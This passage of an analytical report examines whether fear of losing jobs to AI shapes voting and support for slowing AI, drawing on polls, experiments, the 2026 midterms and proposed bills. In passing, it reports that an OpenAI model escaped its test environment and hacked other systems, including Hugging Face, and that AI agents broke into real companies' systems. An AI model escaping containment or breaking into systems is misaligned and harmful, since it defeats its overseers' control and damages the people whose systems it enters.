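These answers suggest that income support alone would leave some displaced workers dissatisfied. The fifth of respondents who wouldn't leave their jobs even for more than their full pay presumably get something else from their work. If earlier automation pushed people towards populists because they lost standing as well as money, these workers might react the same way. The answers don't measure support for a basic income as a policy, because respondents didn't have to consider the taxes that would pay for it.

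### What parties offer frightened workers

Fear of losing work to AI can't do much to change which party people vote for if no party campaigns on it. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find those about AI and work. The model's relevance judgments matched a human coder's in 98% of the cases they checked. They found that the share of such speeches rose from about 0.2% in 2023 to 0.6% in early 2026.

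Investing in AI or helping firms adopt it made up 55% of the responses that politicians proposed. Regulation or restriction made up 22% and training 21%. Compensation, including unemployment benefits, shorter working hours and basic income, made up only 2%, although the workers most at risk from automation tend to want it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced enough identifiable losers to demand compensation.

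The radical right mostly presents AI as an opportunity rather than a threat to workers. Among speeches with a clear position on AI, 80% to 86% of those from the radical right, mainstream conservatives and liberals each did so, while around nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat. A German office worker who fears AI and votes for the radical right is therefore unlikely to be responding to what the party says about AI, though she may be voting out of a more general insecurity.

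Radical-right parties in opposition would have a reason to change their position on AI if layoffs rise, and they could do so quickly. Chueri and Törnberg found that opposition parties described AI as a threat more often than governing parties did, even after accounting for ideology. A government has to defend the economy it runs, while its opponents gain from pointing to lost jobs.

### The 2026 midterms

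The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of whether AI could change how people vote. In the June Reuters poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about someone in their household losing a job to AI.

The partisan gap in worry is, by itself, compatible with almost any effect on the vote. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 61 Democrats and 47 Republicans would be worried, so Democrats would make up 56% of the worried people (61 of 108) and 42% of the others (39 of 92). If worry caused that whole difference, removing it would lower the Democrats' share of the group from 50% to about 42%, a landslide defeat. If party loyalty caused the whole difference, removing the worry wouldn't change any votes.

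AI was not most voters' main concern. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Most voters also expressed concern about petrol and grocery prices, which is a simpler explanation for naming the economy than fear of losing work to AI. But a voter with that fear might well have given the same answer, so these rankings could understate the role of job fears.

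Young voters were less likely to back Republicans for the House of Representatives than they had been to back Trump in 2024, according to PBS News. Weak hiring of people in their early twenties could have contributed, but so could prices or the losses a president's party usually suffers in midterms. The poll can't separate these causes.

Candidates evidently thought the technology industry was worth attacking. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It estimated that these advertisements cost about $60 million, or $440,000 a race. Tech Oversight had found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate in the Democratic primary for the Senate, proposed strict regulation and public ownership of AI, according to The New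 Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*.

Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message unless their own tests had shown that it worked. That is reasonable evidence that the message appealed to voters. But the most common theme was that data centres raise the cost of living or that the industry had bought influence in Washington. Voters can resent higher electricity bills without expecting to lose their jobs, so the advertisements provide little evidence about job fears.

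The AI industry's election spending seems to have achieved little. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how super PACs funded by the industry changed tactics when they faced a backlash from both parties. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election but may not give money to candidates.) One of them, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered, a Senate contest in South Carolina.

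The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The next day, Hashim (2026) wrote in the newsletter Transformer (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. This is a journalist's assessment rather than a statistical estimate, but it fits the polls and the survey results on party choice, although the survey results come from before the election.

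Voters did approve more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. In a Senate race, a voter who dislikes AI but prefers the Republican on taxes has to weigh the two issues against each other, whereas a ballot measure lets her vote against a data centre and still support her party. Fear of AI may therefore affect policy through ballot measures long before it changes who wins elections. However, data centres also use land, water and electricity, so voters may oppose them without fearing for their jobs.

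### Does party loyalty produce the fear?

Democrats and Republicans do different kinds of work, which could explain a gap in how much they fear losing their jobs to AI. Kashmira Konduparty, who reported on the Reuters poll, suggests that political or educational differences may be the cause. Education is unlikely to explain much, because people with and without degrees were about equally worried.

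Arntz and colleagues controlled for jobs more thoroughly and still found political differences in the United States. Among Americans with similar jobs, incomes and education, left-wing respondents were more worried than right-wing ones about rising unemployment, by 0.2 standard deviations, and about inequality from automation, by 0.5. Germans showed no left-right divide on these worries. The technology was much the same in both countries, so American politics probably explains much of the American gap. In both countries, people's worry about becoming unemployed themselves depended more on their work and was higher among those who had been unemployed before, though in the United States it was also associated with politics.

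The party gap looks wider when the question is more general. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points, compared with 14 for household job loss. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern makes sense, because people can see for themselves what AI does to their work, while their views of its risks to the country depend more on whom they trust.

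Trump's position may be widening the partisan gap. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he opposes slowing AI down and that 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled it. Some Democrats may be more worried because they don't trust him to control the technology, and some Republicans less worried because they do. The survey by Arntz and colleagues also took place while Trump was president, so neither it nor the 2026 polls can show whether left-wing Americans fear AI more in general or only under a Republican president.

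Party loyalty can't explain all of the fear, since nearly half of Republicans worry about job losses in their household. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, wanted the government to prioritize protecting American workers. Ortutay and Sanders quote a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who imagines self-driving trucks running day and night and taking his job.

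Few Americans in that poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so the truck driver may want the government to protect his job but have no reason to switch parties over it. That probably explains much of why widespread worry has had little visible effect on votes. If one party became closely identified with the issue, as Trump once was with trade, fear of losing work could start to affect votes more, even if workers were no more afraid than they are now.

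## Does fear for jobs explain public support for slowing AI?

Fear for jobs probably adds to Americans' support for slowing AI, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. It may affect that support more than it affects which party they vote for, since it has had little visible effect on voting. Around two-thirds of Americans say AI is developing too fast, and job loss ranked first in the largest survey of their fears about AI. Experiments have tested job-loss messages and safety messages, but they haven't compared how much each raises support for slower development.

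The answer matters for policy. Generous help for displaced workers might satisfy many people if they want slower AI mainly because of jobs, but it won't if they mainly fear that AI will escape human control.

### How many people want slower AI?

In September 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders report that about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. At least roughly six in ten must therefore have wanted both.

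Other pollsters have asked much the same question about pace. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May, and three weeks later YouGov (2026) found 65%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because everyone in the first poll gave one of the three main answers, while 12% in the second gave none of them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) also include people who weren't sure. The last column of the table leaves these people out.

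| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| Blue Rose Research | Early in the year | 57% | 26% | 2% | 67% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

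Between 65% and 75% of people with a view say AI is moving too fast, with no sign of a rise during the year.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to asking about policy by offering four statements about what American AI companies should do. In September, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), about 60% of the public had already backed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for in 2023.

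Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules for AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). When the choice was between an outright ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was a middle course, apparently binding oversight, only 21% wanted a ban on more powerful AI and 66% preferred the alternative.

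Superintelligence polls have a similar problem. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters might well oppose such a system because they fear losing control of it, but an accountant might oppose it only because it would be better than she is at accounting.

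### What else do people fear about AI?

The largest survey of these fears is Anthropic's Public Record (2026), for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked those that concerned them, and rated how worried they were about each. Anthropic counted any answer above the lowest point of a five-point scale as worry, so the figures include people who were only somewhat worried.

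Job loss was the most common fear overall (64%) and in every state. It was followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Fear of job loss was more common among people with more education, and was nearly 10 points higher among postgraduates than among people who had not gone beyond high school. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs...* (2026) adds that a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%.

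Jobs may not matter far more to the public than safety does, since 73% of people in the Quinnipiac poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Events may explain part of the gap between this result and the one from the list of 20 harms. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real companies. The questions also differ, and someone who skips "rogue AI" in a list may still say she is somewhat concerned when an interviewer asks her directly about human survival.

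Respondents to the Public Record also chose the three actions they thought would best ensure AI benefits humanity. The most popular were legal liability for AI companies (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%), while only 27% chose slowing development. Because 64% of respondents feared job loss, at most 42% of those who feared it (27 of 64) could have chosen slowing development. Most of them therefore didn't see slowing AI as one of the three best actions, though some may have thought that putting safety before growth already included it.

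### Why two common fears don't show a cause

In one survey, 64% of Americans feared job loss, and in another, coincidentally, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Based on these figures alone, anywhere from less than half to all of the people who fear job loss could want slower AI.

Finding that the same people hold both views wouldn't show that fear for jobs explains support for slowing AI either, because a general dislike of AI could cause both. Suppose that half of 100 people dislike AI in general. Among them, 80% fear for jobs and 80% want AI slowed. Among the other half, both figures are 40%. Suppose also that, within each half, people who fear for jobs are no more likely than the rest to want AI slowed. Across all 100 people, 67% of those who fear for jobs would still want AI slowed, compared with 50% of those who don't. The 17-point gap arises only because people who dislike AI are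 more likely to hold each view.

In YouGov's poll from early May, 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs they and their families depend on were pessimistic about its long-term effects on society, compared with 35% of those who weren't worried at all. In CBS News (2026), people who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict its use. CBS suggests that expecting job losses may lead people to support restrictions, but distrust of AI companies could produce both views. In the Public Record, only 15% trusted these companies to make decisions about AI.

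One way to separate the causes is to measure them all in the same people and estimate them together:

*support for slowing = a × fear for jobs + b × fear of losing control + c × trust in AI companies + d × general view of AI + noise*

Here *a* is the extra support that goes with more fear for jobs among people who are alike on the other three.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. They measured support for slowing AI by averaging people's views on public campaigns and government regulation to slow it down. The table shows how much support changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude, after controlling for age, education, income, politics and other characteristics.

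| Attitude | Without perceived risk in the analysis | With perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Perceived risk from AI | – | +0.49 |

The effects of trust in companies and in AI systems fell by about half once Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk, which shows how closely these attitudes overlap. Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor, but the study didn't measure how much of it was fear for jobs. The four questions about risk covered human extinction and harm to the respondent, other Americans and future generations. A translator who expected to lose her clients might well have agreed that AI could harm her personally.

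Some surveys ask about jobs separately. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) measured both concern that AI threatens one's own job and support for developing AI further. But even a regression that includes all the right questions can mislead if the survey measures fear for jobs with one question and fear of losing control with four. Random error will then weaken the measured link between support for slowing AI and fear for jobs more than the link with fear of losing control, so safety will look more important than it is. A regression also cannot show whether fear for jobs came before support for slowing AI. Someone who already wants AI slowed may adopt the argument about jobs because it persuades her neighbours.

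### Testing job-loss and safety arguments

A randomized experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would show one group an argument about job loss, a second group an argument about losing control of AI, a third group both, and a fourth group neither. They would then ask all four whether the government should slow AI development. About 1,600 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points.

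*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest related experiment, which tested only economic arguments. It involved 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. The statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% among people who read nothing, and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points.

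This is good evidence that arguments about jobs increase demand for government intervention. But the statement also promised to protect workers, so some readers may have been responding to that promise. "Intervention" can also mean unemployment benefits rather than slowing AI. Support for regulation rose slightly, but it rose by a similar amount among people who read an optimistic statement about AI, so fear of job loss can't be the reason.

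Battiston and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and co-authors that is more relevant to people's own jobs. Workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. This is the best sign so far that a threat to one's own job can shape demand for restrictions. However, the experiment doesn't isolate that threat, because watching AI do skilled work might also make people wonder what else it could do.

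Other messages about jobs have had little effect. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people told 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than people told 2060, and the researchers doubt that making the threat feel closer would build support for regulation. Participants may not have believed the dates.

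In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. They found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, while human extinction had the least in every demographic group. This suggests that jobs are a better campaign theme than extinction. But an argument that gets people to act may not be the reason they hold their views, and readiness to act isn't the same as support for slowing AI.

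That test also came before the incidents of 2026, which may have made safety arguments more convincing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script cited AI company leaders' warnings about catastrophic risks, which didn't persuade conservatives. In the second, it described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants found this much more convincing, and many were horrified.

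Even before that change, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But they had also heard about jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, and any of these could have been enough to gain their support. Focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't assign the two scripts at random.

More evidence may come from *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the experiment Cornell researchers registered in June 2026. They planned to recruit 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. With groups of that size, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question, nearly twice the effect Battiston and colleagues found on demand for intervention.

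### Do exposed workers and AI users want slowing more?

If fear for jobs were the main reason for wanting slower AI, support should be highest among the people whose jobs are most at risk. The evidence for this is weak. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, in December 2025. Occupation had no significant association with support for regulating AI. They suggest that fears about jobs may be spread across all occupations, which would fit the small differences in expected displacement between more and less exposed American workers. Or people may want regulation for other reasons. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

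Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical policies. A policy that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. This preference was about as strong for AI in policing and warfare as for AI in the workplace, so people seem to want caution even where jobs are not at stake. But someone can prefer safety to innovation without wanting to slow AI down.

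Age is a better test, because retired people have no job to lose. In YouGov's early May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 51% of all adults. Yet only 64% of the under-30s said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over. Fear for jobs can't explain why the oldest group was the most likely to say so. But Ortutay and Sanders report that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than those over 60. Young people may have changed their minds over the summer, or the two samples may differ.

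Party differences also point to other causes. Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 points in September on whether AI is developing too fast, and by 14 points in the June Reuters poll on worry about job loss in the household. If that worry had the same effect in both parties, it could account for at most 14 of the 22 points, and only if everyone who became worried also decided that AI was moving too fast, so its real contribution must be much smaller. Fear of job loss in the Public Record differed even less by party, at 67% for Democrats and 62% for Republicans.

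People who use AI a lot are less likely to want it slowed. Anthropic found that the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were much less likely to say that development should slow or stop, but they supported government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else (74% versus 71%). Bullock and colleagues also found less support for slowing AI among people who often encountered it.

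Comparing AI users with non-users helps to separate people's fear for their own jobs from their general fear of job losses. Among daily users of AI at work, 54% worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. But Hartley and colleagues found that workers who use AI put the risk to their own job higher than non-users do. Heavy users therefore seem to fear more for their own jobs, worry less about job losses in general, and have less desire to slow AI. If fear for one's own job were the main reason for wanting AI slowed, we would expect heavy users to want it more. However, users may also like AI more, and they trust AI companies more, which could explain why they are less inclined to slow it.

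General fear is therefore probably the better predictor of support for slowing AI, as it was of political views in Jacobs' survey of four countries. It is also much more common. Blue Rose Research found that 77% were concerned that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could form, while 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. But general fear is harder to distinguish from a low opinion of AI.

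Trying AI may change people's policy views without changing their fear of job loss. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT did not raise people's fear of being replaced but made them more supportive of progressive social policy.

### Slow AI down, or compensate the losers?

The economic case for slowing AI is that workers can adapt to gradual change more easily than to sudden change. Suppose AI makes 300 of 1,000 clerks' jobs unnecessary, and 75 clerks leave each year anyway. If the jobs become unnecessary within one year, employers would have to dismiss 225 people. Over four years, they could make the same cut without dismissing anyone. Extra time would also let workers finish courses, and let governments see which jobs AI is really replacing before deciding where to spend money.

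Even in the four-year version, employers hire no clerks, so young people lose 300 openings, much as they seem to be losing them now in some exposed occupations. Slowing the development of new models might also do little for clerks in the short run. People still use AI for far fewer tasks than it could speed up, so employers could go on replacing workers for years with AI that already exists.

The case for letting AI proceed is that its gains could cover its losses. If a new system adds $100 billion a year to the economy and costs displaced workers $40 billion, the government could tax the winners, compensate the workers in full, and still leave a gain of $60 billion. A year's delay would forgo that gain. It could also delay medical advances, and curing diseases was the most popular hope for AI in the Public Record, where 48% placed it in their top three. Trump objects that slowing AI would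 give China an advantage. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups shared this worry, but most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

Compensation works only if the government pays it to the right people. It is hard to tell whether someone lost a job to AI or to a recession, and almost impossible to identify someone a firm would have hired if not for AI. Money may not be enough either, since some workers wouldn't give up their job even for more than their full pay. However, *What is Work For?* found that 57% of those who valued their work mainly for its purpose said they would turn to volunteering or caring for others if they had an income but could no longer do their job.

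Voters seem to prefer good jobs to direct income support. When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54% chose making sure good jobs were available, and 17% chose direct income support. It also found that 58% would put help for displaced workers ahead of incentives for technology companies, while 20% would do the reverse. That question's wording was far from neutral, because the option favoring incentives described companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US".

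Blue Rose tests how messages affect support for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose of selecting alarming results. ITIF's strongest complaint is about a test advertisement which said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure with no credible basis. The complaint doesn't undermine the answers to Blue Rose's other questions. However, none of those questions made people choose between slowing AI and compensating workers, so the answers don't show whether voters would accept help for workers instead of a slowdown.

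### Bills that would slow AI

Two proposals in Congress would slow AI directly, and neither is law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* in the magazine Reason (2026). In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

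The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

Polls give some support to both, but a voter who thinks AI is moving too fast might back limits on growth and still oppose a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, more people wanted companies to slow down than to stop. The 86% who supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development took a position closer to the SAFE AI Act's approach.

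Both proposals would limit what AI can do, not how employers use it. That makes sense if the aim is to keep AI under human control, but it protects jobs only indirectly. A limit on new capabilities could protect the job of a lawyer whose work today's models can't do, but it wouldn't stop a call centre from replacing its staff with a chatbot it has already bought. Requiring employers to give a year's notice before replacing staff with AI would help the call-centre workers more, and it wouldn't slow research.

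The timing would also disappoint people who fear for their jobs now. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after the end of the two-year period that workers were asked about in March 2026.
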